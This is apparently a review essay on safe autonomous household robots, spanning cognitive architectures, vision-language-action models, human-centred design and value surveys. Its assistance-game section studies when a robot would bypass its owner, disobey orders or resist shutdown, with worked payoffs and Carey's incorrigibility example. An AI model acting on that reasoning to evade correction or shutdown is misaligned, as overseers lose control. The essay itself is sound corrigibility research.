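# Cognitive architectures and human-centred design for safe interaction with autonomous robots

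## Cognitive architectures, human-centred design and what counts as safe

An autonomous embodied system is a machine with a body that selects its own actions from what it senses. Examples include factory arms that work beside people, home robots that fetch and tidy, humanoids, and self-driving vehicles. The class excludes welding arms that repeat a stored path behind a fence and remotely piloted machines, because neither select their own actions. In *From bits to atoms*, a survey of safety in these systems, Feng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) stress the loop between machine and surroundings. The machine's actions change what it senses next, and physical dynamics can amplify a mistake in perception or planning before anything corrects it.

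Cognitive architectures and human-centred design are both meant to keep an autonomous robot's choices compatible with what people intend and value. A cognitive architecture specifies how the robot's perception, memory, goals and decisions connect. In human-centred design, designers start from the needs, limits and values of the people affected and test each version with them. A team can use both approaches or neither. Reducing injuries, making a robot that people like and making its model answer safety questions correctly are three separate outcomes.

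### One decision cycle

A cognitive architecture is a fixed organisation of perception, memory, goals, reasoning and action selection that an agent uses to produce its behaviour. The best-known examples are ACT-R and Soar. Researchers built ACT-R mainly to model human thinking and Soar mainly to produce general-purpose artificial agents, but the two share most of their structure. Laird (2022), in *An Analysis and Comparison of ACT-R and Soar*, explains that learning can add facts and skills to their memories but cannot alter their modules or the links between them. Sarathy, Wilson and colleagues (2016), in *Enabling Basic Normative HRI in a Cognitive Robotic Architecture*, describe DIARC, an architecture from robotics, as a set of connected components for vision, navigation, planning and spoken language.

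Suppose a kitchen robot runs on an architecture of this kind, and a man at the table says, "Could you bring me my tea?"

Input from cameras and microphones first updates working memory, which holds the robot's current picture of the scene and its goals. In Soar and ACT-R, that picture consists of three-part statements, each with an object, an attribute and a value, such as "the mug's location is the counter" or "the mug's contents are tea". The robot then updates the picture from declarative memory, its long-term store of facts and experiences, which might add that fresh tea is hot. Retrieval depends partly on activation, a number that reflects how recently and how often the system has used an item. This suits everyday work, but a fact the robot seldom needs, such as that a toddler visits on Fridays, may be hard to retrieve when it matters.

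Next the robot must infer what the man wants. Neither Soar nor ACT-R has a module for this; as Laird notes, planning and language processing have to arise from long sequences of simple cycles. A programmer therefore either writes the knowledge in as rules or attaches a separate component. *Some essential skills and their combination in an architecture* (2016) describes a design for collaborative robots that uses separate components. One predicts intentions and determines the robot's current goal, while another interprets the movements of nearby people.

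Once it has a goal, the robot compares possible actions, such as carrying the mug now, letting it cool or asking whether the man wants milk. In Soar, rules fire in parallel to propose and rank the candidates, and the architecture then selects one. ACT-R selects a single rule by how well it matches the situation and by its utility, a learned estimate of its worth. Norms, the rules about what a social setting requires, allows or forbids, can be added at this stage as further rules or as a separate check. Sarathy and colleagues proposed adding a component to the existing DIARC architecture that compares each planned step with remembered situations before the robot carries it out.

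When Soar's rules cannot settle a choice, the architecture declares an impasse and sets up a smaller problem to resolve it. *From Cognitive Architectures to Language Agents* (Fan and Lan, 2026) describes how Soar then compiles the solution into a new rule so that it need not repeat the search. An impasse could give a robot a point at which to hesitate, but only an unresolved choice triggers one, not danger itself. A robot whose rules clearly rank "carry on" first will carry on even if that ranking is bad.

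Finally, the robot acts and monitors the result. The motor module returns a status such as busy, success or failure, perception takes in the changed scene, and selection begins again. In models of human thinking, each selection represents about 50 milliseconds and produces one internal action, so fetching tea takes many cycles. Even one pass through the steps from sensing to monitoring usually takes more than one cycle.

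This arrangement gives engineers a readable record, so after a mishap they can look up which statements were in working memory and which rule the system selected. It does not guarantee that the statements were true. If the vision system never reports a child, for example, no rule about children will fire.

### One network, and one network supervising another

A vision-language-action model does the same job with far fewer visible parts. It is a neural network that turns camera images and a verbal instruction directly into robot movements, with no entry such as "the tea is hot" that an engineer could read. OpenVLA, an openly available example with seven billion adjustable parameters, was trained on nearly a million demonstrations on real robots. At each step it outputs seven numbers, which specify a change in the gripper's position, a change in its orientation, and whether it opens or closes.

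Something like these entries may still exist inside the network. Lu, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Probing a Vision-Language-Action Model for Symbolic States*, trained simple classifiers (linear probes) on OpenVLA's internal activations as it moved bowls in a simulator. Probes on most of the network's 33 layers could predict, with over 90 per cent accuracy, facts such as whether a bowl was on a plate or in the gripper. The team fed these predictions to DIARC as beliefs, so that the architecture could in principle catch contradictions, such as a bowl being both on the plate and in the drawer.

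The result is promising, but the evidence is thin. The training and test data came only from episodes in which OpenVLA succeeded, whereas a safety monitor matters most when the system fails. Lu and colleagues also left uneven labels unbalanced, so a probe that always answers "no" would score 95 per cent on a relation that holds in one frame out of twenty. DIARC only monitored, and intervention was left for later work.

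The layered systems of 2025 and 2026 handle oversight differently, by placing an embodied reasoning model above the model or controller that moves the body. The embodied reasoning model is a vision-language model that plans the robot's steps. In Google DeepMind's *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), for the task "pack the suitcase for a trip to London", the upper model looks up the weather, breaks the task into steps and passes each step to a vision-language-action model. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* (Hansen and Xu, 2026) presented a successor to the upper model that follows progress on continuous video, and *Gemini Robotics 2.5* (Parada, 2026) announced a newer vision-language-action model that November.

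*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a position paper from Grid Robotics, describes how such layers should fit together. A reasoning layer at the top interprets the request and chooses the next step. A middle layer contains callable skills, such as grasping or finding an object, and a control layer at the bottom keeps the body stable. The control layer typically runs between 50 and 1,000 times a second, while a frontier model in the reasoning layer may take several seconds to tens of seconds to make one decision. The paper therefore adds a fast event monitor outside the layers, which watches for people entering the workspace and can slow or stop the body under preset rules without waiting for the reasoning layer.

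The paper also calls for more monitoring than a status report of "success" provides, because a gripper can close as commanded without picking up the cup. After each step, the reasoning layer should check whether the lower layer accepted the command, whether the movement has ended, whether the intended physical effect holds, and whether that effect is what the person wanted.

This nominally resembles the cycle of a cognitive architecture, with goals, memory, selection and monitoring all present. Fan and Lan warn that shared labels can mislead, since a "memory" may be a searchable archive in one system and only a log in another. They compared ten older architectures with modern language-model agents, mostly software agents without bodies, and found that the modern ones had adopted much of the storage machinery but less of the control. Some combinations appeared in none of the systems they reviewed,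 including one that links the agent's uncertainty to how it spends its effort and to when it interrupts itself and stops. Their coding is provisional, and no second coder has yet confirmed it. If they are right, this missing combination could be useful in a machine that operates near people.

Older cognitive architectures can be combined with newer language models. *Using Natural Language for Human-Robot Collaboration in the Real World* (2025) describes a system controlled by the cognitive architecture Soar, with a language model that translates between speech and symbols and supplies common-sense knowledge. The work has so far used a simulated household.

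### The human-centred design cycle

ISO 9241-210, the international standard on human-centred design for interactive systems, guides the people who build the machine. After planning the project, a team studies the context of use, which covers who will use the system, for what tasks and in what surroundings. The team then specifies what the users require, produces a design, often starting with sketches or mock-ups, and evaluates it against the requirements, usually by having people try it. If the design falls short, the team returns to whichever activity needs revision and repeats the cycle until the design meets the requirements. The standard uses the term "human-centred" rather than "user-centred" because it also covers people whom a system affects even if they never use it.

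The man at the table is a user of the tea robot, but his three-year-old is not, and a team that interviewed only buyers might never hear of her. A team that spent a few mornings in family kitchens would see children run through them. It might then require a lidded mug, a route that keeps to the far side of the counter, or a rule that the robot carries no hot drinks while a small child is at home. None of these requires the robot to reason about children at the moment of danger. Human-centred design is attractive for safety mainly because it can remove a hazard that a cognitive architecture would otherwise have to recognise every time.

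Human-centred design can miss rare events. Suppose a child runs into the robot's path once in a thousand deliveries. A trial of 200 deliveries then has about an 82 per cent chance (0.999^200) of containing no such incident, and the participants may be entirely satisfied. The standard lists preventing harm to health and safety among the aims of the process, but a team can follow every step and still measure mostly convenience and comfort.

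### Instruction, intention and values

An instruction is what a person says, an intention is what they are trying to bring about by saying it, and values are what they care about across situations, whether or not those values come to mind at the time. The man's instruction is "Bring me my tea", and his intention is to drink it warm at the table. If the mug is cracked, a robot that follows the instruction literally defeats that intention. The man also values the child's safety, and would think it absurd to have to mention it.

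*Envisioning Agentic Robotics* handles the first distinction well. Its reasoning layer is meant to bring about a state of the world that satisfies the user, which may require asking a question, inferring an unstated preference or accepting a change of mind. Feng and colleagues likewise define alignment as coherence between a system's behaviour and human intent. But intent is an incomplete target. The child may intend to grab the shiny mug, and a man in a hurry may intend something that puts her at risk. Any system that serves the user's intent therefore also needs a way to protect everyone else in the room. Whether that protection belongs in the architecture, in hard limits on the robot's body or in the design process is one of the main disagreements in the field.

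Intention recognition means inferring people's intentions from their movements, gaze or words. A robot can use it to help the man sooner or to predict where the child will be a second from now.

### Physical, semantic and perceived safety

Physical safety is the absence of injury from contact, falls or released energy. It is the kind of safety engineers have worked on longest, and industrial standards limit the force and pressure of robots that may touch people. The evidence behind such limits is uneven. Hamad, Nertinger and colleagues (2023), in *A Concise Overview of Safety Aspects in Human-Robot Interaction*, point out that most impact experiments used the bodies of older adults, which leaves wide uncertainty for younger adults and even more for a three-year-old.

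Semantic safety is the avoidance of actions that are harmful because of what the objects, people and situation are. For example, moving a mug half a metre is usually harmless, but it is dangerous if the mug holds boiling tea and a child's hand is where the robot will put it down. Limits on force and speed do not account for this, because the robot can scald someone without touching them. Conversely, a model can correctly identify hot tea as a hazard and still misjudge the robot's stopping distance. Feng and colleagues observe that an instruction with no harmful words can still lead to a dangerous movement, and that checks on meaning alone do not establish whether the robot can physically carry out the action safely.

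Perceived safety is how safe a person feels near the robot, which can differ from how safe they are. A slow, courteous robot carrying an overfull mug feels safer than it is, while one that brakes sharply with an empty tray is alarming but harmless. Feelings can still have physical consequences. Hamad and colleagues review experiments in which a robot's speed and closeness affected how often people moved involuntarily from startle or surprise, and a startled person can knock a mug. The same experiments showed that people got used to the robot quickly, so they can come to feel safer even though the robot is no less dangerous.

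### From design to injury

Testing any of these designs means examining a causal chain. A design feature changes what the robot does, which changes how people respond. The robot's behaviour and people's responses together change people's exposure to a hazard, and exposure sometimes leads to injury. A study may provide evidence for one of these links while the rest are assumed.

Suppose the robot is halfway to the table with an open mug of hot tea when the child runs in. The design feature is an event monitor of the kind *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* describes. If the child comes through a door three metres away at two metres a second, the robot has a second and a half before she reaches it. A reasoning model that needs five seconds will finish well after that. A control loop running 50 times a second has 75 updates in which to respond, provided that the monitor has detected her.

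When something goes wrong, a robot usually enters a safe state in which it stands still with its motors braked. But if a robot carrying a mug of tea brakes hard near a child, the tea keeps moving and spills over the rim towards the child. It might be better for the robot to slow smoothly, hold the mug level and draw it in over the counter. A safety monitor can therefore work exactly as specified and still produce the wrong behaviour, because its designers chose a safe state for collisions rather than spills.

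People's reactions also affect safety. The child may stop, swerve or reach up, and a spoken warning may bring her father to his feet or make her turn towards the voice. Baxter (2016), in *Memory-Centred Cognitive Architectures for Robots Interacting Socially with Humans*, argues that people expect certain behaviour from anything they treat as a social partner, so a robot should follow human habits closely enough for people to predict it. That seems right for the father, who may read a slowing arm correctly, but a three-year-old's expectations are hard to know. The father's response also depends on trust calibration, which is how well his reliance on the robot matches its reliability. If a hundred flawless deliveries have taught him to stay in his chair, the monitor has added one safeguard but removed another, his readiness to step in.

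Exposure now depends on how close the hot tea gets to the child's skin and how much of it there is. Whether this causes an injury, and how severe, depends on the tea's temperature, the child's clothing, how soon someone gets cold water on the burn, and the child's skin, which is thinner than an adult's. A lid on the mug would interrupt the chain of events here, whatever had gone wrong earlier.

Use over time adds a further complication, which a simple product makes visible:

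$$\text{injuries} = H \times e \times p$$

Here $H$ is the number of hours people spend near the robot, $e$ is the number of hazardous encounters per hour, and $p$ is the share of encounters that end in injury. Suppose a new design halves $e$ and leaves $p$ unchanged. If the family likes the new robot so much that they spend three times as many hours near it, injuries rise by half. A fair comparison would also have to include the scalds that happen when parents carry the tea themselves.

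Few studies observe the whole chain. Most report a proxy for injuries, such as distance kept or reported trust, and its usefulness depends on the links between it and harm. The main kinds of evidence cover different parts of the chain.

| Kind of evidence | What it can test | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Theoretical argument | Whether the proposed chain is coherent, and where it could fail | How often it fails |
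| Interviews, surveys and design workshops | Which hazards and values designers should consider | What people do beside a working robot |
| Demonstrations with purpose-built robots | Design feature to robot behaviour, in staged scenes | Behaviour in scenes nobody staged |
| Proofs and engineered limits | Design feature to robot behaviour, in every case that fits the assumptions | Whether a real kitchen or road fits them |
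| Benchmarks | Design feature to a model's answers or simulated actions | Physical behaviour and everything after it |
| Experiments with people | Robot behaviour to human response, and sometimes to exposure | Injury, which researchers may not risk, and years of habit |
| Injury records, crash data and investigations | Exposure to injury, and sometimes the whole chain in reverse | Which design feature made the difference, unless similar machines without it provide a comparison |

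## Theoretical arguments for and against building values into the architecture

Researchers give three main reasons for building values into a robot's architecture instead of adding rules or physical limits afterwards. Some hold that a machine can only develop ethical behaviour if it has the right kind of body and upbringing. Others point out that explicit goals in the architecture let people find and correct bad ones. A third group accepts that a robot will never know exactly what people want, and tries to show mathematically that a robot designed to account for this uncertainty has a reason to let people stop it. All three reasons concern how a design feature affects what the robot does, which is the first link in the chain from design to injury.

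### The developmental argument

Morasso (2026), in *Bio-inspired cognitive robotics vs. embodied AI for socially acceptable, civilized robots*, contrasts two ways of making an intelligent robot. One gives it a foundation model, a large neural network that developers train on vast amounts of text, images or other data. The other gives it a brain-like architecture and brings it up. The groundwork is in a review from the same institute, the Italian Institute of Technology, where Sandini, Sciutti and Morasso (2025), in *Mutual human-robot understanding for a robot-enhanced society*, proposed "baby" robots that start with a minimal set of abilities and learn from human companions. As a set of premises, the argument runs roughly like this:

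1. Knowledge and problem-solving ability do not make an agent ethical.
2. People acquire their ethical sensitivity by growing up in a body, among others who teach them.
3. A foundation model absorbs information without living through any of this, so it stays "ethically agnostic" however much it absorbs.
4. A robot that did live through something like it could acquire ethical sensitivity too.

Morasso concludes that the developmental route is the better bet for robots that society can accept, and he offers this as a working hypothesis.

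The premise about knowledge is easy to accept, since a swindler may know the law very well. The premise about upbringing is harder to accept, because torturers and slave owners also had bodies, childhoods and teachers, and some were affectionate parents. Embodiment and social development are therefore not enough to make someone ethical. Morasso partly answers this objection by claiming only that people have a propensity to ethics, which needs careful education and suitable institutions before it becomes wisdom. But if education decides whether that propensity turns into kindness or cruelty, a robot's safety depends on what its companions teach it. Someone still has to choose the lessons and check that the robot has learned them, and developers face much the same problem with a foundation model.

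The human case also does not show that a body is necessary. Every moral agent we know of has a body, but also a language, an evolutionary history, parents and something to lose, and nobody can observe these separately. Omitting evolution is awkward because a human infant is born with dispositions that make it responsive to other people, whereas a baby robot starts with whatever its designers supply. The robot would also lack some of what Morasso thinks matters in humans, such as an awareness of death. Hot tea does not hurt a robot's arm, and an engineer can restore its memory from a backup.

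Calling a model "ethically agnostic" can mean that the structure of its network favours no particular values. That is true, but it is equally true of Soar, which will run both cruel and kind rules. The phrase can also mean that the model does not care about anyone, which may be true but does not determine whether it will hand boiling tea to a toddler. The meaning most relevant to preventing injuries is that the model's choices do not respond to ethically relevant differences. This is an empirical claim, and benchmark scores on semantic safety already provide evidence about it.

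Morasso considers repairing foundation models by choosing the training data with ethics in mind or by attaching a system of values to the finished model. He objects that neither guarantees reliable, consistent behaviour once the machine is fully autonomous. This is fair, but a good upbringing would not guarantee such behaviour in a robot either. He also appeals to Isaac Asimov's stories, in which robots with fixed laws meet cases their makers did not foresee. The stories illustrate how rules can conflict, but they are not evidence of how often real machines would fail.

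The largest gap is that nobody has raised such a robot. In 2025 Sandini and colleagues put both foundation models and the developmental route decades from application, and their review did not cover ethics. Their estimate for foundation models now looks pessimistic, given layered systems such as Gemini Robotics 1.5, though these still fall well short of the collaboration Sandini and colleagues had in mind. Their estimate for the developmental route stands. Morasso proposes building the developmental kind of robot on neuromorphic chips, whose circuits imitate networks of neurons and combine memory with processing, but he acknowledges that no solid general theory exists for designing algorithms for them. He suggests starting from the Always-On architecture, which builds up its own picture of its surroundings from continuous experience but does not yet have a neuromorphic version.

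An upbringing would also bring hazards. A human infant is too weak to do much damage while it learns, but a robot strong enough to lift a kettle would need limits on its force, or a barrier, throughout its childhood. People's safety would depend on those restrictions during that time. Robots with individual upbringings are also harder to test. Sandini and colleagues consider a single template for mass production less promising than the baby robot, but the template has one clear safety advantage, because engineers can pool the experience of a thousand identical machines and correct a fault in all of them at once. Until they correct it, however, all thousand machines will have the same fault.

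### The transparency argument

The case for transparency rests on the readable record that a cognitive architecture keeps of the robot's goals and beliefs. When the robot causes harm, engineers can use this record to trace the harm to a component and repair it, and investigators can use it to find out who made the relevant design decision. Repeated repairs should reduce the harm the robot causes, even if it has no moral sensitivity.

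Suppose the kitchen robot leaves a mug of hot tea at the edge of the table, within the child's reach. An engineer finds in the record that a rule ranked "deliver quickly" above "keep hot things out of reach". She reverses the ranking and runs the same scene again, and the robot puts the mug in the middle of the table. She can also ask what the robot would have done if it had known that the child was at home. With a vision-language-action model, she would probably have to collect new demonstrations, retrain the model and then check that nothing else had changed. The developmental route would lose much of this advantage, since a robot whose values emerged from years of experience might have no ranking to reverse.

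The argument depends, however, on the stated goals being the ones that drive behaviour. An entry such as "keep people safe" can sit in working memory with little effect on what the robot does. In ACT-R, the rule "carry it now" may have a high utility after a hundred quick deliveries, and an engineer can't tell from the number whether safety contributed to it. In Soar, a compiled rule may keep firing after a toddler joins the household, even though the reasoning behind it never allowed for one. An entry's wording can also imply more protection than the code provides. "Keep people safe" might be implemented only as a check that nobody is within half a metre of the arm, and a robot can pass that check while it spills tea on someone a metre away.

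Engineers can test whether an entry affects a robot's choice by replaying the episode with the entry deleted or reversed. If the robot makes the same choice, the entry played no part in it. This test is easy and exact in a symbolic architecture, at least for the part of the system that makes decisions, but much harder in a neural network. Lu and colleagues' successful probes on OpenVLA show only that the information is present in the network, which may move the arm without using it. To show that the network uses the information, a researcher would have to alter the activations and see the movement change.

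In layered systems, the robot's movement can also differ from its written plan. The upper model may produce the instruction "carry the mug level, well away from the child", while the network below moves the arm much as people moved it in the training demonstrations. If the mug spills, the plan will be an accurate record of the instruction but will not explain the spill well.

Even when the goals do drive behaviour, a fault may have no single location. Suppose the vision component takes a third of a second to report a moving child, but the planner assumes it takes a tenth. Each component may meet its own specification, so an engineer who inspects them one at a time will find no fault. Repairs can also have side effects. If an engineer ranks "keep hot things out of reach" above every other goal, the robot may stand in the kitchen holding the tea for as long as the child is in the room.

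Transparency makes correction easier, but it reduces harm only if someone reads the record, recognises a bad ranking and corrects it. Often that happens only after an injury, so the benefit goes to later families. A manufacturer may also keep its logs private, or use them to blame the father for standing in the wrong place when its own testing was at fault.

### Assistance games

Neither argument explains how a robot should act while its values are still wrong or incomplete. Morasso accepts that people should always be able to override a decision they have delegated to a machine. However, a machine that can plan and pursues a fixed objective has a reason to prevent this, even without a survival instinct, because it will not achieve the objective once switched off.

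*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) proposed a different kind of objective. In what researchers now call an assistance game, a human and a robot act in the same environment and receive the same reward, which the human's preferences determine. The human knows these preferences, but the robot starts with only a prior, a set of probabilities over what they might be, and updates it as it watches what the human does. A robot that sees its owner make coffee every morning should conclude that she wants coffee and help her get it, rather than come to want coffee itself. Both players gain when the robot learns the human's preferences, which gives the human a reason to teach it and the robot a reason to ask.

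*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies this idea to shutdown. The robot can take a planned action immediately, bypassing the human. It can also announce the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off, or it can switch itself off, which has a utility of zero.

Take an action that is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.7 and −20 with probability 0.3. The robot knows these odds but cannot tell which case it is in. Acting at once is worth

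$$0.7 \times 10 - 0.3 \times 20 = 1.$$

If the robot waits and the human always judges correctly, she allows the action when it is good and stops it when it is bad, so waiting is worth $0.7 \times 10 + 0.3 \times 0 = 7$. The gain of 6 is the expected loss that she prevents. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that, with a perfectly rational human, waiting is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad. Waiting helps because her decision carries information about her preferences. A robot that treated her use of the switch as a random event with no such information, like a lightning strike that disabled it, would gain nothing by waiting.

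Now let the human err at a rate $e$ in both directions, so that she sometimes stops a good action and sometimes allows a bad one. The value of waiting becomes

$$0.7(1-e)(10) + 0.3\,e\,(-20) = 7 - 13e.$$

This falls below 1, the value of acting at once, when $e$ exceeds 6/13, or about 0.46, so almost anyone who does better than a coin toss is worth waiting for. That result assumes the human errs equally often in both directions, which people rarely do. If $f$ is the share of good actions that the human stops and $m$ the share of bad actions she allows, waiting is worth $7(1-f) - 6m$.

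| Person who judges | Good actions stopped | Bad actions allowed | Value of waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never errs | 0% | 0% | 7 |
| Errs one time in ten | 10% | 10% | 5.7 |
| Errs less when more is at stake | 27% | 12% | 4.4 |
| Approves everything | 0% | 100% | 1 |
| Tosses a coin | 50% | 50% | 0.5 |
| Stops almost everything | 90% | 5% | 0.4 |

Asking an owner who has stopped paying attention and approves everything adds nothing, since the robot would do the same thing without asking. A very nervous owner lets almost no harm through, but her decisions are still worse overall than a coin flip. The robot's calculation would favour bypassing her, which few people would want a household robot to do.

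### Human error

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge the problem of human error. They imagine a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, and remark that it would be irresponsible to show the child a big red off switch. The car's task is clear and the child's judgement is poor, so under their theory, the car should not defer. In *Should Robots be Obedient?*, Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2017) show that a robot that infers a fallible human's preferences from her orders, and acts on that inference, does at least as well on average as one that always obeys, provided its model of the human is correct. However, it can do better only by sometimes disobeying.

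How much this matters depends on the kind of mistakes people make. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use a formula in which mistakes become rarer as the stakes rise. The third row of the table applies it with a moderate amount of noise, and the robot still benefits considerably from waiting. Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues (2017), in *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game*, criticised the original analysis for depending on this formula and on bell-shaped beliefs, and extended it to other beliefs and other kinds of irrationality. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) models the human as having limited reasoning capacity and treats her choice as a signal the robot can learn from. Both papers improve on the original, but people near a moving robot often have very little time to decide when the stakes are high, so mistakes may be most common when they do the most harm.

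Asking also has drawbacks. At an error rate of one in ten, waiting beats acting by 4.7, so asking is not worthwhile if the burden of the interruption exceeds that. A robot that asks about every mug will also tire its owner, which will raise the error rate used in the calculation. *The Oversight Game* (2025) addresses the problem of when to call on scarce human oversight.

The payoff of zero for switching off may be the least realistic number in the game for a robot with a body, because a sudden stop can spill the tea. If stopping has a payoff of −5 instead, the value of waiting for a perfect judge falls from 7 to 5.5, and the break-even error rate falls from 46 to 30 per cent. The case for deferring to people therefore depends partly on engineers giving the robot a safe way to stop.

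### Wrong models of what people want

A more serious objection is that an overconfident robot will ignore its owner when it most needs correcting. Suppose the true probabilities of good and bad outcomes are 0.7 and 0.3, but the robot puts the chance of a good outcome at 0.99. By its own calculation, acting is worth 9.7 and waiting for a perfect judge is worth 9.9, so waiting is better only if the human errs less than about 2 per cent of the time. The robot will therefore bypass an owner who errs one time in ten and gain an average of 1, when waiting would have gained it 5.7. Designers cannot avoid this by making the robot as uncertain as possible, because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show, excessive uncertainty makes it less useful, and the loss grows with the number of actions it has to choose among.

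Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, shows that a single programming error can remove a robot's incentive to obey. In his example, the human has one of two preferences, with equal probability. A risky action is worth 2 under one preference and −50 under the other, while a cautious action is worth 1 under both. In one robot out of ten, a programmer has typed a plus for a minus, and the robot computes +54 where the true value is −50. That robot takes the risky action whatever the human orders, because it calculates that the action is best under either preference. A faulty robot is paired with a human for whom the risky action is worth −50 in 5 per cent of cases, which gives an expected loss of 2.5, more than the largest possible gain of 2. Adding a shutdown order does not help, because the faulty robot is already certain which action is best.

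In Carey's example, it does help if engineers hard-code a stop that the robot obeys without weighing it up. The human can then order the cautious action and stop any robot that disobeys, which gives an average value of 0.9. But the stop fails if the robot can plan to avoid every situation in which it works. Rewarding the robot for shutting down does not solve the problem either. If the reward is large, a robot without the fault shuts itself down and does nothing useful. If the reward exactly balances what the robot expects to lose, a trivial advantage or disadvantage decides whether the robot avoids the switch.

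Milli and colleagues had examined a different error, in which the robot's model leaves out something the human cares about. Suppose the model includes only two preferences, speed and tidiness, each of which a person may value a little or a lot. The father says, "Leave the mug where it is", because he has seen the child. Leaving the mug halfway across the kitchen is slow and untidy, so it is not the best action under any combination of those preferences, and the robot will not obey. In simulations with ten actions and ten features per action, robots that lacked relevant features obeyed less than they should have, and could do worse than a robot that always obeyed. Robots with superfluous features erred towards obedience and still learned what the human wanted.

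One reply is to give robots richer models than seem necessary. Another is to begin with a probationary period. Milli and colleagues had their robot obey its first ten orders while it checked how often its model, given each order alone, would have led it to choose the same action. If the model is adequate, the order and the robot's choice should nearly always match. If they often differ, the model is missing something, and the robot keeps obeying. In their simulations, this check improved results when features were missing and did not worsen long-run results when none were.

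Carey replies that such a safeguard catches some errors but leaves the robot uncorrectable when it makes others. A further worry in the kitchen example is that the first ten orders may all come on mornings when the child is asleep. Carey would prefer a shutdown mechanism that depends on one small module that engineers can verify, rather than on the robot computing everything about human values correctly. This is the best argument for keeping at least part of the protection outside the architecture's reasoning about values. Assistance games are still useful, since a robot that usually defers for good reasons will need its hard stop less often.

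Later work on assistance games has relaxed some assumptions and kept others. *AssistanceZero* (2025) scaled these games to about $10^{400}$ possible goals in the building game Minecraft. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) still assumes, as the original did, that the human and the robot both know the robot's starting probabilities, which someone using a robot at home would not know. *Human Control* (2023) proves that a robot in an assistance game will respect shutdown requests under four conditions, including that the human never requests a shutdown needlessly and that the robot knows what the human has observed.

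In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (2024), the human and the robot see different parts of the situation. *The Oversight Game* summarises the result as showing that private information can lead even a robot with the right objective to resist shutdown. Suppose the robot's gripper detects that the mug is slipping, and the father, who cannot feel this, presses stop. A robot that shares his preferences might take half a second to put the mug down before stopping. The father cannot distinguish this from a faulty robot ignoring him, so he cannot safely assume that the robot is working properly.

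The basic game also includes only one human. If that human is a father, his child's burn counts only as far as his preferences include it, and a visitor's burn may count for less. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues mention groups of people with competing objectives as a possible extension. A robot that moves among bystanders will ordinarily face such groups, and the mathematics of deferring to one person does not determine who should be able to switch it off when two people disagree.

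### What theory alone cannot establish

These arguments can show that a design is coherent, and sometimes that it must fail. Carey used one small example to refute the idea that uncertainty about values makes a robot correctable whatever else is wrong with it. Other conclusions depend on quantities that theory cannot supply. Whether deference is beneficial in the kitchen depends on how likely the tea is to spill, how often the robot's estimate of that is badly wrong, how much is lost by stopping, and how good the father's judgement is when he has a second and a half to decide. His break-even error rate could be 46, 30 or 2 per cent, depending on the other numbers. To find his actual error rate, researchers would have to test him with a working robot and a mug of cold water, and count his mistakes.

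## Interviews, surveys and design workshops on what people want from robots

In an assistance game, the robot infers what a person wants by watching her. Designers can also ask people what they want before the robot is built, when hazards are still cheap to remove. They use interviews, surveys, and workshops in which future users discuss or try out an early version.

### How researchers find out what people value

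Value-sensitive design, which Batya Friedman and colleagues developed, is the best-known method. *Rethinking How AI Embeds and Adapts to Human Values* (Tzeng and Dignum, 2025) describes it as a combination of conceptual, empirical and technical investigations. Designers identify the people the machine will affect and the values that may be at stake, interview or observe those people, and examine how particular features support or damage those values. Like the ISO standard on human-centred design, the method also covers indirect stakeholders, who never use the machine.

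Interviews about a particular robot in a particular setting, such as a corridor, leave designers less to interpret than questions about values in general. Tzeng and Dignum give the example of a polluting factory, which one person defends because jobs are good for the community and another opposes because pollution is bad for it. Both appeal to the same value. *Understanding the Process of Human-AI Value Alignment* (McKinlay, De Vos and colleagues, 2025) reviewed 172 papers and noted that guidelines too often describe values in vague language, which developers then have to interpret and may interpret inconsistently.

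The way researchers collect opinions also determines whose opinions they get. In *Making Sense of Robots in Public Spaces* (2025), two hidden operators steered wheeled trash barrels among passers-by, and a colleague interviewed people who had just interacted with the barrels. This method reaches bystanders whom a customer survey would miss, but people who disliked the barrels enough to avoid them were unlikely to be interviewed.

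### Values in the research literature

Abbo, Belpaeme and Spitale (2025), in *Concerns and Values in Human-Robot Interactions*, compiled a list of values specific to social robots in healthcare, education and private homes. They began by searching four databases for papers published between 2006 and 2023. The search returned 2,079 records, of which 734 remained after filtering and removing duplicates, and 43 met all their criteria. Of these 43 papers, 24 are about healthcare and only one is about the home. Two reviewers extracted 235 passages and sorted them into 24 topics under nine values.

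The team then invited 14 European specialists in the ethics and philosophy of technology, six of whom agreed to take part. In two online sessions of about two hours, the six looked for values in four invented scenarios, criticised the draft list and discussed how context affects it. They replaced honour with dignity and equality with equity. They also separated agency, the physical freedom to act, from autonomy, the freedom to decide without outside pressure. The final list has 26 topics under eight values.

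| Value | Hopes | Worries |
|---|---|---|
| Agency | Independence from other people; no physical force by the robot | Dependence on the robot |
| Connectedness | Company; help in reaching other people | A substitute for human company |
| Privacy | Access to one's own data; openness about monitoring | Recording of bystanders; constant presence in private rooms; profiling |
| Autonomy | None listed | Emotional attachment; manipulation |
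| Equity | Treatment according to need; clear accountability | Bias against groups; failure to adapt to individuals |
| Dignity | Disclosure that the robot is a machine | Pretended feelings; humiliation at being left to a machine |
| Virtue | A good example | Practice in unkindness |
| Welfare | Education; freedom from judgement; wellbeing; safety | None listed |

General lists of human values are quite different. The psychologist Shalom Schwartz's revised theory has 19 basic values, including power and tradition, which he traces to needs that all people share. Moral foundations theory has six pairs, such as care and harm or loyalty and betrayal. Abbo and colleagues started from what happens between a person and a robot, so their list includes pretended feelings. By fairness they mean adapting to each user's needs, whereas moral foundations theory stresses justice and rights. Because a robot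 feels no unease when two of its values conflict, as they also point out, any hesitation has to come from its designers.

Tradition, loyalty and authority have no obvious counterpart among the eight. Perhaps they matter less with robots, but all 43 papers came from researchers working in North America or Western Europe, and Abbo and colleagues acknowledge that the specialists' views were mainly Western too.

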